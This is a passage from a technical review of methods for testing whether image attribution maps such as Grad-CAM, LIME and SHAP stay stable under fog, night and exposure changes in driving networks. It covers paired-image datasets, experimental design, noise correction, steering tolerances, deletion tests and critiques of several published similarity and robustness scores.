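| Top left | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Top right | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Bottom left | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Bottom right | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Sum | 3.3 | 1.425 | | |

The peak of the map moves from the top left to the bottom right, and this change is correct. In clear air, channel 1 contributes 2.5 to the score and channel 2 contributes 0.8. In fog, the contributions are 0.625 and 0.8, so channel 2 now matters more. In this network, the cells of the map add up to the class score in both conditions. If the next-best class scores 1.2 in both, the label also stays the same, and a test that requires a stable map whenever the label is stable would wrongly count this as a failure of Grad-CAM.

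The last two columns show what a person would usually see, because plotting software tends to rescale each heat map so that its peak is 1. The bottom right cell contributes 0.6 in both conditions, but on the rescaled maps it goes from faint to brightest because the network lost most of its evidence at the top left and found nothing to replace it. A person who sees only the rescaled maps could conclude that the network had found new evidence at the bottom right. These are very different diagnoses for a vehicle, and an engineer can tell them apart by keeping the unscaled values, or at least by recording the class score next to each map.

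A Grad-CAM peak can also jump without any such loss. Suppose channel 1 responds only at the top left, channel 2 responds only at the bottom right, and the class score is the larger of the two channel averages. With averages of 1.00 and 0.99, the whole map sits at the top left. If a trace of haze swaps the two values, the whole map moves to the bottom right, while the score stays at 1.00 and both channels are almost as active as before. The map jumps because the score function has a corner where the two averages are equal. This is the kind of corner described at the start of the section, here in the layers after the last convolution.

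One can distinguish this jump from the effect of the fog by recording the activations and the Grad-CAM weights separately for each image. In the fog example, the activation of channel 1 falls to a quarter of its original value and the weights stay at 0.5 and 0.2. In the haze example, the activations change by one per cent, but the weight that had been zero becomes the only nonzero weight.

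## Setting up the comparison: what to vary and what to hold fixed

Comparing two attribution maps is useful only if we know what differed in the images, the settings of the explanation method, and the network's output. The steps below run from obtaining the images to deciding whether the map should have changed. A bad choice at any step can make a sound method look unstable or hide a real fault.

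### Step 1: Obtain pairs of images

The easiest way to get a pair of images is to edit a photograph. ImageNet-C, a standard set of altered ImageNet pictures, contains blur, noise, brightness changes and similar corruptions at increasing severities. Every pixel keeps its position, so the edit is the only difference between the two images. But the edit is made after the camera has recorded the image, and as Baek and colleagues point out, the electrical signal from the sensor limits what any later processing can achieve. A darkened daylight photograph keeps most of its detail, whereas one taken in dim light may never have contained that detail.

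For their own photographs, they pointed a real camera at a screen. For each picture and lamp setting, the test set has 27 combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture, plus five shots on automatic exposure, because the camera can choose different settings each time. The scene is the same in all five, so differences among their attribution maps show how much a map varies in ordinary use. A sensor change should count as an effect only if it changes the map by more than that. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) extends the design to 192,000 photographs of objects that don't emit light. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes these objects as printed pictures under six kinds of lighting, so the scenes are still flat.

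With a simulator, researchers can change the weather and hold everything else fixed. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to render images from identical camera positions in clear weather, fog, night and low sun. To make runs repeatable, they fixed the time step, made sure each steering command took effect at the intended moment, and switched off the background loading of textures. They left out rain because CARLA draws it with a random element. Their night images still contain a second change, because the car's headlights come on and brighten about a quarter of the pixels.

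The camera positions for every condition should come from one drive. If the network drives the route separately in each condition and fog changes the steering, the car takes a different path, and frames paired by time soon show different places.

Ghalan and colleagues first tried to produce fog from a physical formula. It matched CARLA's fog images fairly well ($R^2=0.848$ in the road region), but the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the rendered fog. Fog that looks right to us can therefore affect a network quite differently. Rendered fog may differ from real fog in the same way, and all their evidence comes from the simulator. *DeepRoad* (2018) and *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) raise the same doubt, because they use generative networks to add snow and other conditions to driving images. A generative network might also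 redraw a kerb or a lane marking, in which case the explanation map should change.

Real matched photographs avoid this doubt, but their viewpoint is no longer controlled. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, drove the same routes in Switzerland in good and bad conditions and used GPS to match 4,006 images of fog, night, rain and snow to clear daytime images. Each bad-condition recording has only one of these four conditions. However, the camera was outside the windscreen at night and in normal conditions but behind it in fog, rain and snow, so the images in a clear–fog pair also differ in whether they were taken through glass.

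The alignment is only approximate. Bruggemann, Sakaridis and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Model Adaptation for Cross-Condition Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, warn that the viewpoints can differ substantially and that moving cars and pedestrians differ too. They used such pairs to train a network that labels every pixel. Its accuracy score was 64.7 when they matched whole images, 63.6 when they matched patches at the same position, and 65.9 when they warped one view onto the other before matching patches. Thin objects such as street poles often stayed misaligned after the warp.

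On VGG's 14-by-14 Grad-CAM grid, an object that shifts by about 137 pixels in a 1,920-pixel frame moves by a whole cell. Anyone using ACDC should warp the maps into the same view and leave out areas where the warp is unreliable. RobotCar and Boreas, two other driving datasets, cover the same route several times, so comparing two clear-weather drives would show how much of the difference between maps comes from misalignment alone.

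*WeatherProof* (2024) has about 174,000 real images, in pairs that differ almost only in the weather. These pairs match more closely than ACDC's, so *WeatherProof* looks like a better starting point for fog, rain or snow in ordinary scenes.

### Step 2: Vary one factor, then combine factors

Comparing a summer noon with a winter night mixes changes in light, foliage, road surface and traffic. Mallak and Maalouf (2026) offer a better design in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*. They describe a driving environment by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather, time of day, and the other road users present (cars or animals). They then test each network in environments that differ from its training environment in exactly one, two or three factors, using the same routes and random seeds for every network.

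The factors allow 96 environments in theory. Each environment differs from only 8 others in a single factor and from 24 in two, so testing single-factor changes from one environment is practical even when testing all 96 isn't.

Changes still need to be tested in combination, because their effects are not additive. Moving from rural to urban roads and moving from day to night each lowered driving success by about 31% on average, but making both changes lowered it by only 29%. Changing from spring to summer and from day to night together lowered it by 81%. These figures measure driving performance, not attributions. The test scenes also differed from the training scenes, so the images do not form matched pairs. A study of attributions could use the same arrangement of factors but render the same view in every condition.

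To see whether fog and darkness interact, one needs four versions of each view. For a region $i$ with score $\phi_i$, the interaction is

$$I_i=\phi_i^{\text{foggy night}}-\phi_i^{\text{foggy day}}-\phi_i^{\text{clear night}}+\phi_i^{\text{clear day}} .$$

Suppose a kerb scores 0.20 on a clear day, 0.30 on a foggy day and 0.35 on a clear night. If the effects of fog and darkness added up, it would score 0.45 on a foggy night. If it scores 0.60 instead, the interaction is 0.15, and testing fog and darkness separately would not reveal it. The calculation needs the original scores, not maps rescaled to a peak of 1.

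The strength of each factor matters too. Ghalan and colleagues blended each clear image with its foggy, night or low-sun version in varying proportions, and found a steering network whose worst case was at an intermediate strength. A test with only clear air and full fog could miss the point where a map changes most. (A half-and-half blend isn't the same as fog of half the density, so the intermediate images are a little less realistic than the ends.)

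### Step 3: Fix the settings of the explanation

Most software explains whichever label has the highest score, as Vascotto and colleagues do in their tests. If fog changes the label from "coyote" to "wolf", the two maps explain different labels. The usual remedy is to explain "coyote" in both images. One should also decide in advance whether to explain the raw class score or the probability, because the probability of "coyote" can fall just because the score for "wolf" has risen.

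The Grad-CAM layer should stay the same, since another layer may have a different grid. The comparison also needs a rule for choosing the SHAP baseline, because with a fixed baseline, SHAP values can change when only the exposure has changed. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) finds that LIME's masked copies are often unrealistic, and that filling the gaps with a generative model makes explanations less sensitive to the method's settings. But the model may fill a gap differently in a foggy image than in a clear one. If the fillings aren't saved, it is hard to tell later whether the fog or the filling changed the explanation.

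For LIME, the cleanest comparison computes the superpixels on the clear image and reuses them on the foggy one, so that new boundaries don't change the scores. This works for testing whether the evidence the network uses has changed, but not for testing whether LIME will be stable in use, because it hides LIME's sensitivity to superpixel boundaries. A vehicle in fog has no clear image of the same view, so its superpixels have to be computed from the foggy one.

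It is best to run the comparison both with superpixels shared between the two images and with fresh ones computed for each image, and to report the results separately. If the maps agree well with shared superpixels and poorly with fresh ones, the segmentation is causing the disagreement. Maps with different superpixels can be compared by giving each pixel the score of the superpixel that contains it. With real pairs such as ACDC's, sharing superpixels makes sense only after warping one image to align with the other.

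Using the same random seed to give both images the same masks removes much of the sampling noise from the difference between their explanations, which makes small changes easier to see. But one seed may give an unrepresentative result, so the comparison should be repeated with several seeds. The next step also requires different seeds for the two images.

### Step 4: Measure repeat-run agreement in both conditions

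If a study compares one LIME map from a clear image with one from a foggy image, it will count variation from LIME's random sampling as an effect of fog. The same problem can be less obvious in other measures of stability. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) scores stability by the spread of a method's maps over ten noisy copies of an image. One of the methods it scores, RISE, averages the network's outputs over many randomly masked images. Unless every copy gets the same masks, the spread for RISE includes variation from the masks as well as from the noise.

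Suppose that LIME maps of the same image correlate at 0.80 across seeds, in clear air and in fog, and that clear maps correlate with foggy ones at 0.72. We can treat each map as a fixed part, which unlimited sampling would recover, plus a random error. If the errors are independent of each other and of the fixed parts, the correlation between the fixed parts is

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{\text{clear,fog}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{clear,clear}}\;r_{\text{fog,fog}}}}=\frac{0.72}{\sqrt{0.80\times 0.80}}=0.90 .$$

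Most of the apparent disagreement was therefore noise. A deterministic Grad-CAM with the same raw correlation of 0.72 needs no correction, because its repeat-run agreement is 1. Fog therefore changed the Grad-CAM map considerably more than it changed the other method's explanation.

If agreement in fog is only 0.65, the corrected figure becomes 1.00, and there is no evidence that fog changed the underlying LIME map. Someone who measured agreement only in clear air would have reported 0.90 instead.

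The errors must be independent, so the runs being compared cannot share a seed. If we ran LIME twice on one image with the same seed, the two maps would correlate at 1.00, and dividing by 0.80 would give an impossible 1.25. The formula is also meant for ordinary correlation and is at best approximate for rankings or for the overlap of the top ten regions. When agreement is low, small errors in measuring it change the result a lot.

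Averaging several runs is safer than relying on the correction. If single maps correlate at 0.80 and their errors are independent, two averages of ten maps each would correlate at about 0.98. The raw correlation between the clear and foggy averages would then be about 0.88, close to the corrected 0.90.

### Step 5: Separate the pairs by what happened to the output

A change in the explanation map has a different meaning when the network's prediction has also changed. For a classifier, it helps to sort image pairs into those with the same label and similar confidence, those with the same label but lower confidence, and those with a different label. Averaging over all three groups could hide that a method is unstable in the first and unresponsive in the last.

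A steering angle almost never stays exactly the same, so a control network needs a tolerance. *DeepTest* (2017) makes the point that a road image usually has no single correct angle and a car can safely tolerate small variations. One degree sounds strict, but whether it is depends on the speed. Ghalan and colleagues derive a limit from the room the car has in its lane. A steering error $\delta$ that lasts for a time $T$ moves a car with wheelbase $L$ and speed $v$ sideways by about $v^2T^2\delta/2L$. If the car has a distance $c$ to spare on each side, the largest acceptable error is

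$$\delta_{\text{tol}}=\frac{2Lc}{v^2T^2}\quad\text{(in radians)}.$$

Their car had 0.668 metres to spare on each side and drove at 20 miles per hour. For an error lasting about 1.85 seconds, a duration they fitted on one of their two roads, the tolerance was about 0.84 degrees. At 60 miles per hour and the same duration, it would be a ninth as large, about 0.09 degrees. They apply the limit to the sustained error, not the largest error in any one frame, because a brief error hardly moves the car sideways.

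Other studies are much more lenient. *Incorporating Orientations into End-to-end Driving Model for Steering Control* (2021) allows 5 degrees and mentions earlier work that allowed 6. DeepRoad tries limits from 10 to 40 degrees. With its artificial snow, a network called Chauffeur makes 4,839 inconsistent steering predictions at the 10-degree limit and 653 at 40. The limits may differ partly because some apply to the steering wheel and others to the front wheels. The steering wheel typically turns about 15 times as far, so a tolerance can't be interpreted without knowing which of the two the network controls.

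For robots, too, the tolerance depends on the task. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) grades changes in detection as minor, small, moderate or large, counts only the last two as failures, and lets task experts set the boundaries. An engineer should choose the tolerance before looking at the maps, then repeat the analysis with a stricter and a looser one. If the conclusion changes, it depends more on the tolerance than on the explanation method.

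### Step 6: Ask whether the map was right to move

Some studies assume that the map from the clear image is the correct one. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2020), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, trained networks to reproduce the Grad-CAM map of the original photograph when given a blurred copy. In one example, the map for "fish" lies on the fish in the sharp picture and on the man holding it in the blurred one. Zhang and colleagues call the second map misleading, but accept that it represents what the network considers important in the blurred image. If it does, moving the map back to the fish would hide a fault in the network.

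The *deletion test* offers a way to check. It hides the regions that a map scores highest, a few at a time, and records how far the output falls. In the version used by Gan and colleagues, the result is

$$D(x,m)=\frac{1}{f(x)}\int_0^1 f\bigl(x_{m,q}\bigr)\,dq ,$$

where $x_{m,q}$ is the image $x$ without the fraction $q$ of its pixels that the map $m$ scores highest. A lower value is better, because it means that hiding those pixels made the output fall sooner.

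One could run this test with both maps on both images. This two-by-two check is a suggestion, not an established method, but Gan and colleagues already do part of it when they score one map on ten noisy copies of its image. The fog example from the previous section shows how to read the results. There, fog weakened the evidence at the top left, and the peak of the Grad-CAM map moved to the bottom right. If hiding a cell removes exactly that cell's contribution to the class score, the values of $D$ are:

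| | Clear image | Foggy image |
|---|---|---|
| Map from the clear image | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Map from the foggy image | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Each map scores better on its own image, so the change in the map was justified. If the clear-image map had also scored better on the foggy image, the explanation method would be the more likely cause of the change. Only values in the same column are comparable, because fog changes both the model's starting output and the effect of hiding parts of the image.

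The haze example gives a third result, a near tie between the two maps on both images. The class score there was the larger of two nearly equal channels, and the whole map jumped between corners. Hiding the corner that the map highlights lowers the score only from 1.00 to 0.99, because the score then comes from the other channel, and hiding the other corner leaves it at 1.00. In a real test, a tie could mean that the network has backup evidence, or that the deletion test cannot tell good maps from bad ones.

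The second possibility is serious because deletion creates images unlike any the network has seen. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, hid random pixels in photographs and got strange new labels even though most of each picture was still visible. Across four networks, ordinary deletion often failed to separate real attribution maps from random ones. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) explains that when the output falls, we can't tell whether the hidden patch's location or its unnatural appearance was responsible.

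When conditions are compared, the appearance of the patch can also favour one image. A black patch is conspicuous at noon but may be almost invisible at night, and a grey patch blends into fog. The test may also favour an explanation method that uses the same filling. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object in general to evaluations that share the assumptions of the methods being tested, and testing grey-filled LIME with grey-filled deletion clearly does this.

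Cohen and colleagues propose using an image generator to replace the highlighted patches with realistic content meant to depict the network's second choice of label. Their scores separated real maps from random ones much better and agreed more with people's preferences. The agreement with people is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a map can look sensible to a person and still misrepresent what the network used. The method also needs a second-choice label, which a steering network does not have.

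A more modest remedy is to use several fillings and add controls. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses both the average colour and a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, and for the blend it removes pixels from most to least important and in the reverse order. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which tests explanations of Earth-system models with continuous outputs, also removes inputs in random order and in order of their size. These controls would add two rows to the two-by-two check, a random map and a map of pixel brightness. If the foggy map can't beat both on the foggy image, its advantage over the clear map means little. Even a good result concerns only the network's output, as *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) stresses, because the test doesn't check the internal computation that produces it.

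For a steering network, the quantity to record is the absolute change in steering angle. Another option is to move the highlighted regions instead of hiding them. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017) did this with PilotNet, an early steering network. Shifting the highlighted objects sideways changed the steering angle almost as much as shifting the whole image, and shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. The edited images aren't entirely natural either, because they have visible seams, but they still contain a road for the network to follow.

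## Scoring how similar two attributions are

Most studies reduce each pair of attribution maps to a single number, and the same pair can be similar by one score and dissimilar by another. The Grad-CAM maps from the fog example show how large the disagreement can be. The map was $(2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6)$ in clear air and $(0.5, 0.125, 0.2, 0.6)$ in fog, with values listed in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right.

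| Score | Value for this pair |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.52 |
| Spearman correlation (of the ranks) | 0.60 |
| Structural similarity, original values | 0.23 |
| Structural similarity, peaks rescaled to 1 | 0.54 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.9$ | 0.87 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.5$ | 0.46 |

All of these values are correct. They differ because each score leaves out different information, so researchers have to choose a score before anyone sees the results.

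### Pearson correlation and structural similarity

For two maps $a$ and $b$ with the same cells, *Pearson correlation* is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}},$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the average values of the two maps. It ignores overall strength. If fog halved every cell, the correlation would be exactly 1, even though the network had lost half its evidence.

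Correlation also ignores distance. Suppose a 14-by-14 map has one bright cell and the rest are zero. If the bright cell moves to the next position, the correlation drops from 1 to −0.005, the same as if it had moved to the opposite corner. Top-$k$ overlap and rank-biased overlap have the same problem. In real photographs taken on two separate drives, a small difference in viewpoint may therefore lower the score more than the weather does. Averaging each map over larger cells before the comparison reduces the problem but loses detail.

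*Structural similarity* (SSIM) comes from research on image quality, and Daroya and colleagues chose it because it is based on human perception:

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\bar a\bar b+C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\bar a^2+\bar b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}.$$

The first factor in the numerator and denominator compares the average values of the maps. The second compares how the cells vary, using the variances $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$. The small constants ($C_1=0.01$ and $C_2=0.03$ in their version) prevent division by zero. Unlike Pearson correlation, SSIM falls when a map gets weaker, which is why the fog pair scores only 0.23. Rescaling both peaks to 1 removes the difference in peak strength and raises the score to 0.54, so readers need to know how the maps were scaled to interpret a reported SSIM.

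Software often computes SSIM in small windows and averages the results. Where both maps are blank, the constants in the SSIM formula make the score 1. If 90% of the windows are blank in both maps, the average will be around 0.9 even when the highlighted regions have nothing in common. LIME scores are especially likely to be inflated this way because LIME maps have only a few non-zero superpixels. But Daroya and colleagues got similar results when they replaced SSIM with Pearson correlation, so the choice between the two may affect individual scores more than the ranking of methods.

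### Overlap of the top regions

Someone reading a heat map mostly looks at its brightest parts. *Top-$k$ overlap* is the share of the $k$ highest-scored regions that two maps have in common:

$$T_k(a,b)=\frac{|\text{Top}_k(a)\cap \text{Top}_k(b)|}{k}.$$

Top-$k$ overlap ignores the order within the top $k$ and everything outside it. In the fog pair, the top left and bottom right cells swap first and second place, so the overlap is 0 for $k=1$ and 1 for $k=2$. Two random maps with $n$ regions share $k/n$ of their top $k$ on average. This chance level is 0.5 for $k=2$ and four cells, so a study should report it next to the score.

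When a method samples at random, the number of ranks worth comparing depends on how many would stay the same in a second run. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run a method 50 times on one input and estimate the distribution of each feature's score. They define the distance between two features as 1 minus the ratio of the area their distributions share to the area they cover together. The *k-stability* of the explanation is the largest $k$ for which every pair of features in the top $k$ is at least a chosen distance apart.

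If the scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and their true values differ by $\Delta$, the distance is

$$d=\frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose two superpixels have true LIME scores of 0.30 and 0.26. With $\sigma=0.02$ their distance is 0.81, and with $\sigma=0.04$ it is only 0.55. Under a threshold of 0.8, their order is reliable in the first case and not in the second. Conti and colleagues tested this only on tables of data, but it suggests a sensible rule for images: measure k-stability on both the clear and the foggy photograph, and compare no more ranks than the smaller value allows.

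*Rank-biased overlap* (RBO) avoids choosing a single $k$. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed it for comparing the results of search engines. It averages the top-$d$ overlap over all depths $d$, with weights that shrink as the depth grows:

$$\text{RBO}(a,b)=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}\,T_d(a,b).$$

The *persistence* $p$ sets how fast the weights shrink with depth. At $p=0.9$, the first ten ranks carry about 86% of the total weight. For the fog pair, the overlaps at depths 1 to 4 are 0, 1, 0.67 and 1. The score is 0.87 at $p=0.9$ but 0.46 at $p=0.5$, which puts much more weight on the disagreement at the first rank.

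An image has a finite number of regions, but the sum runs to infinity. If software stops the sum after the fourth region, the fog pair scores 0.22 at $p=0.9$, and even two identical maps score only $1-0.9^4=0.34$. The usual remedy is to assume that the overlap at the last depth continues forever, which gives the 0.87 in the table and a score of 1 for identical maps. Two studies that treat the rest of the sum differently can therefore report very different values for the same pair.

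Ties are another problem, because Grad-CAM and LIME both score many regions at exactly zero. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, show that sorting tied items by ID inflates RBO, because the items then appear in the same order in both lists. Suppose an image has ten regions, and one map highlights only region 9 and the other only region 10. Sorting the zero-scored regions by number gives an RBO of 0.77 at $p=0.9$. Averaging over all possible orders of the tied regions gives 0.63, and Corsi and Urbano show how to compute this average without listing the orders. Both values look high for maps that share no highlighted region, because both lists eventually include the same ten regions. Comparing a random map in the same way would give the value to expect by chance.

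### Why dividing by pixel distance misleads

The scores so far ignore how much the image changed. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola take this into account by searching a small neighbourhood $B_\epsilon(x)$ of the image for the largest ratio

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}\frac{\lVert e(x)-e(x')\rVert_2}{\lVert x-x'\rVert_2},$$

where $e(x)$ is the attribution for image $x$. They also propose a version that searches only among the other images in the test set. They say that no single value is ideal, and use the ratio to compare methods. Their search allowed 200 evaluations for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. A shorter search tends to find a smaller maximum, so the true worst cases for LIME and SHAP may be even larger than the reported ones.

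For methods that sample at random, the ratio of the change in attribution to the change in the image has no upper limit. If two LIME runs on the same image differ by 0.1, dividing that difference by an ever smaller change in the image gives an ever larger number.

The ratio works poorly for fog and exposure because they change nearly every pixel. Suppose fog changes every value in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. The image then moves a distance of about 78. The two Grad-CAM maps in the fog example are 1.55 apart, so the ratio is 0.020. If faint noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 moves the image by about 3.9 and the map by only 0.1, the ratio is 0.026. The map therefore scores as less stable under noise that barely altered it than under fog that moved its peak to the opposite corner.

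Pixel distance is also a poor guide to how much the content has changed. Turning one 16-by-16 patch from black to white changes the image by a distance of only 28, less than brightening every pixel by 0.1 does, even if the patch contained the only pedestrian in the picture. The ratio is still useful for comparing methods on the same pairs of images, but not for judging whether a method is more stable under fog or under noise.

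### Dividing by the change in the network

Agarwal and colleagues keep the idea of a ratio and replace the pixel distance with a measure of how the network changed:

$$\max_{x'}\ \frac{\bigl\lVert (e_x-e_{x'})/e_x\bigr\rVert}{\max(\Delta,\ \epsilon_{\min})}.$$

The numerator is the relative change in each feature's score, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. $\Delta$ can be the relative change in the input, the relative change in the network's internal representation (for example, the activations of a hidden layer), or the change in its *logits*, the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. High values mean an unstable explanation. The maximum covers only altered inputs that keep the same label.

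Relative change works poorly for Grad-CAM because many cells are exactly zero, and a cell that rises from 0.001 to 0.1 counts as a 99-fold change. A plain distance between the maps is safer. With this distance as the numerator, the output ratio in the fog example is 0.83, because the map changes by 1.55 while the class score falls by 1.875. In the haze example, where the map jumped because two channel averages swapped order, the map changes by 1.41 but the score stays at 1.00, so the denominator is just $\epsilon_{\min}$ and the ratio is very large. The output ratio therefore distinguishes map changes that accompany a change in the network's evidence from those caused by a corner in the score function.

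The output ratio fails when a network reaches the same score from different evidence. If the coyote classifier switches from using the animal to using the branches and its logits stay the same, the map should change, but the ratio counts that change as severe instability. Dividing by the change in the internal representation should avoid this, since the two photographs would activate the hidden layer differently. But someone has to choose the layer, and a representation can also change in ways that do not affect the output. Agarwal and colleagues tested their ratios on three tabular datasets with very small input changes, so it is not yet known how the ratios behave on images taken in bad weather.

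Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, use the output to choose which images to compare, and do not divide by anything. They count an image $\tilde x$ as similar to $x$ if

$$|F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert x-\tilde x\rVert_2\le\rho,$$

where $F_y$ is the logit of the predicted label. *Output Similarity-based Robustness* (OSR) is the average distance between the attribution for $x$ and those for similar images:

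$$\text{OSR}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\,\lVert e(x)-e(\tilde x)\rVert_2 .$$

A lower value means a more robust method. The similar images come from a small image generator trained on about 1,500 copies of each photograph and penalised when the logit changes too much.

Kiourti and colleagues trained one accurate network and one deliberately poor one on each of three image datasets. OSR ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks. The order changed between networks under an older measure, which compares attributions for nearby images with the same label. On one dataset, the older measure ranked integrated gradients last for the accurate network and fourth for the poor one. The researchers conclude that OSR measures the attribution method rather than the quality of the network.

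An unchanged ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because a score could give the same ranking everywhere and still be wrong. OSR uses plain distances, so a method with small scores will look robust on every network unless the study normalises the maps first. The published examples also use a generous tolerance of $\delta=5$. If the other logits stay the same, a fall of 5 in one logit can lower its probability from 0.99 to 0.40. Kiourti and colleagues did not test LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM.

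The definition is still useful for weather tests, which don't need a generator if matched images are available. One can keep only the pairs with nearly equal outputs and average the distance between their maps. For a steering network, the tolerance on the steering angle replaces $\delta$.

### Scores that require the map to respond

The scores above measure only stability, so a map that never changes, such as a fixed blob in the centre, gets a perfect score. Among the real methods tested by Kiourti and colleagues, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was the second most robust but the least faithful to the network. Several studies therefore measure responsiveness as well as stability, usually by checking whether the map changes when the label does.

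Daroya and colleagues call their combined score COSE. *Consistency* is the average SSIM over pairs of images with the same prediction, after they reverse any shift, flip or rotation. *Sensitivity* is the average of $1-\text{SSIM}$ over cases where the prediction changed, either because the image changed or because they used an earlier version of the network from partway through training. COSE is the harmonic mean of the two:

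$$\text{COSE}=\frac{2\times\text{consistency}\times\text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency}+\text{sensitivity}}.$$

A constant map has a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is 0. But a map can still score fairly well without reflecting the prediction. If the average SSIM is $s$ whether or not the prediction changed, consistency is $s$, sensitivity is $1-s$, and COSE is $2s(1-s)$. A blend of a fixed blob and random noise could have $s=0.5$, which gives a COSE of 50%. The seven methods in the study have overall scores between 54.6% and 64.7%, and the baseline for judging them should be 50%, not 0.

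Even a plain map of pixel brightness, which ignores the model, can score high on sensitivity, because strong distortions change both more pixels and more labels. Daroya and colleagues found that stronger changes of colour and brightness lowered consistency and raised sensitivity, leaving COSE roughly level. In a fog study, COSE could therefore stay level while the maps become less consistent as the fog thickens. Reporting consistency and sensitivity separately, with a brightness map as a control, would reveal this.

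Tan, in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, avoids relying on changes of label. The score, SenC, tests whether the regions that affect the output when hidden are also the ones that affect the map. Tan hides random sets of superpixels 5,000 times per image and records two things for each mask $M_i$: the change in the network's confidence, $\Delta P_i$, and the Spearman correlation $\rho_i$ between the original attribution and the new one. This gives two totals for each superpixel $k$:

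$$S_k^{\text{output}}=\sum_i(1-\Delta P_i)\,M_{ik},\qquad S_k^{\text{map}}=\sum_i \rho_i\,M_{ik},$$

where $M_{ik}$ is 1 if superpixel $k$ is visible and 0 if not. SenC is the Spearman correlation between the two lists of totals. A second version hides groups of the network's weights instead of parts of the image.

On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, Grad-CAM scored 0.05 and the best method, DeepLift, scored 0.35. A random explanation scores about 0. Grad-CAM's grid is very coarse for such small images, which may explain part of the gap. Tan did not test LIME or SHAP because they take too long to run thousands of times per image.

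A constant map can still score well on SenC. Every $\rho_i$ is 1 for such a map, so the second total is the number of masks in which the superpixel was visible. That number varies a little by chance, and the same variation enters the first total because both use the same masks, which raises the correlation. If no mask affects the output, the two totals are identical and the constant map scores 1. Dividing each total by the number of masks in which the superpixel was visible would remove the problem, as would using separate masks for the two totals. Tan also acknowledges that masked images look unlike anything in the training data, a weakness SenC shares with the deletion test.

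### A constant map and the 2025 robustness metric

Sarkar, Bora and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps*, propose a score for Grad-CAM and its relatives. They divide each clean image into superpixels, use the same superpixels for the noisy copy, rank them by their average map value, and compare the two rankings using RBO with $p=0.9$. The score is

$$\text{RM}=\underset{\text{label unchanged}}{\text{median}}(\text{RBO})\ \times\ \text{AUC}.$$

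The first factor measures consistency. The AUC measures how well a low RBO predicts that the label has changed. It is the probability that a random pair whose label changed has a lower RBO than a random pair whose label stayed the same, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

A constant map, which ignores both the image and the network, gives the same ranking for the clean and noisy images, so its RBO is always 1 and its median RBO is also 1. Since the RBO never varies, it can't predict anything, and the AUC is 0.5. The constant map therefore scores $1\times0.5=0.5$. This is higher than all 960 scores in the paper's main tables, which cover six methods, four networks, five datasets and eight kinds of disturbance and have a maximum of 0.481.

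The constant map's score depends on how the software cuts off the infinite sum in RBO, which Sarkar and colleagues don't specify. If the sum stops at the last of $m$ superpixels with no correction, identical rankings score $1-0.9^m$. They set one segmentation algorithm to 120 superpixels and tuned the others to give similar numbers. At $m=120$, the constant map still scores 0.5 to five decimal places. It would fall below 0.481 only if the sum stopped at 31 superpixels or fewer. The paper also gives examples with an RBO of 0.855, which requires at least 19 superpixels. At 19, the constant map would score 0.43, level with the best result for Grad-CAM. The objection therefore holds under any plausible cut-off, although an early one would weaken it slightly.

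Some of the published numbers are hard to reconcile with the formula. EigenCAM, which shows the main pattern in a layer's activations regardless of class, scores between 0.64 and 0.76 under weak noise, well above every other method. Sarkar and colleagues explain that weak noise rarely changes the label, so the score mostly reflects consistency. But the formula always multiplies by the AUC, so a score of 0.755 requires an AUC of at least 0.755. An AUC that high is surprising for a map that hardly changes, and if labels rarely change, it may also rest on very few images. Under medium noise, EigenCAM scores about 0.215. If the AUC is at least 0.5, the median RBO would have to be 0.43 or lower, yet the paper describes EigenCAM's maps as almost invariant.

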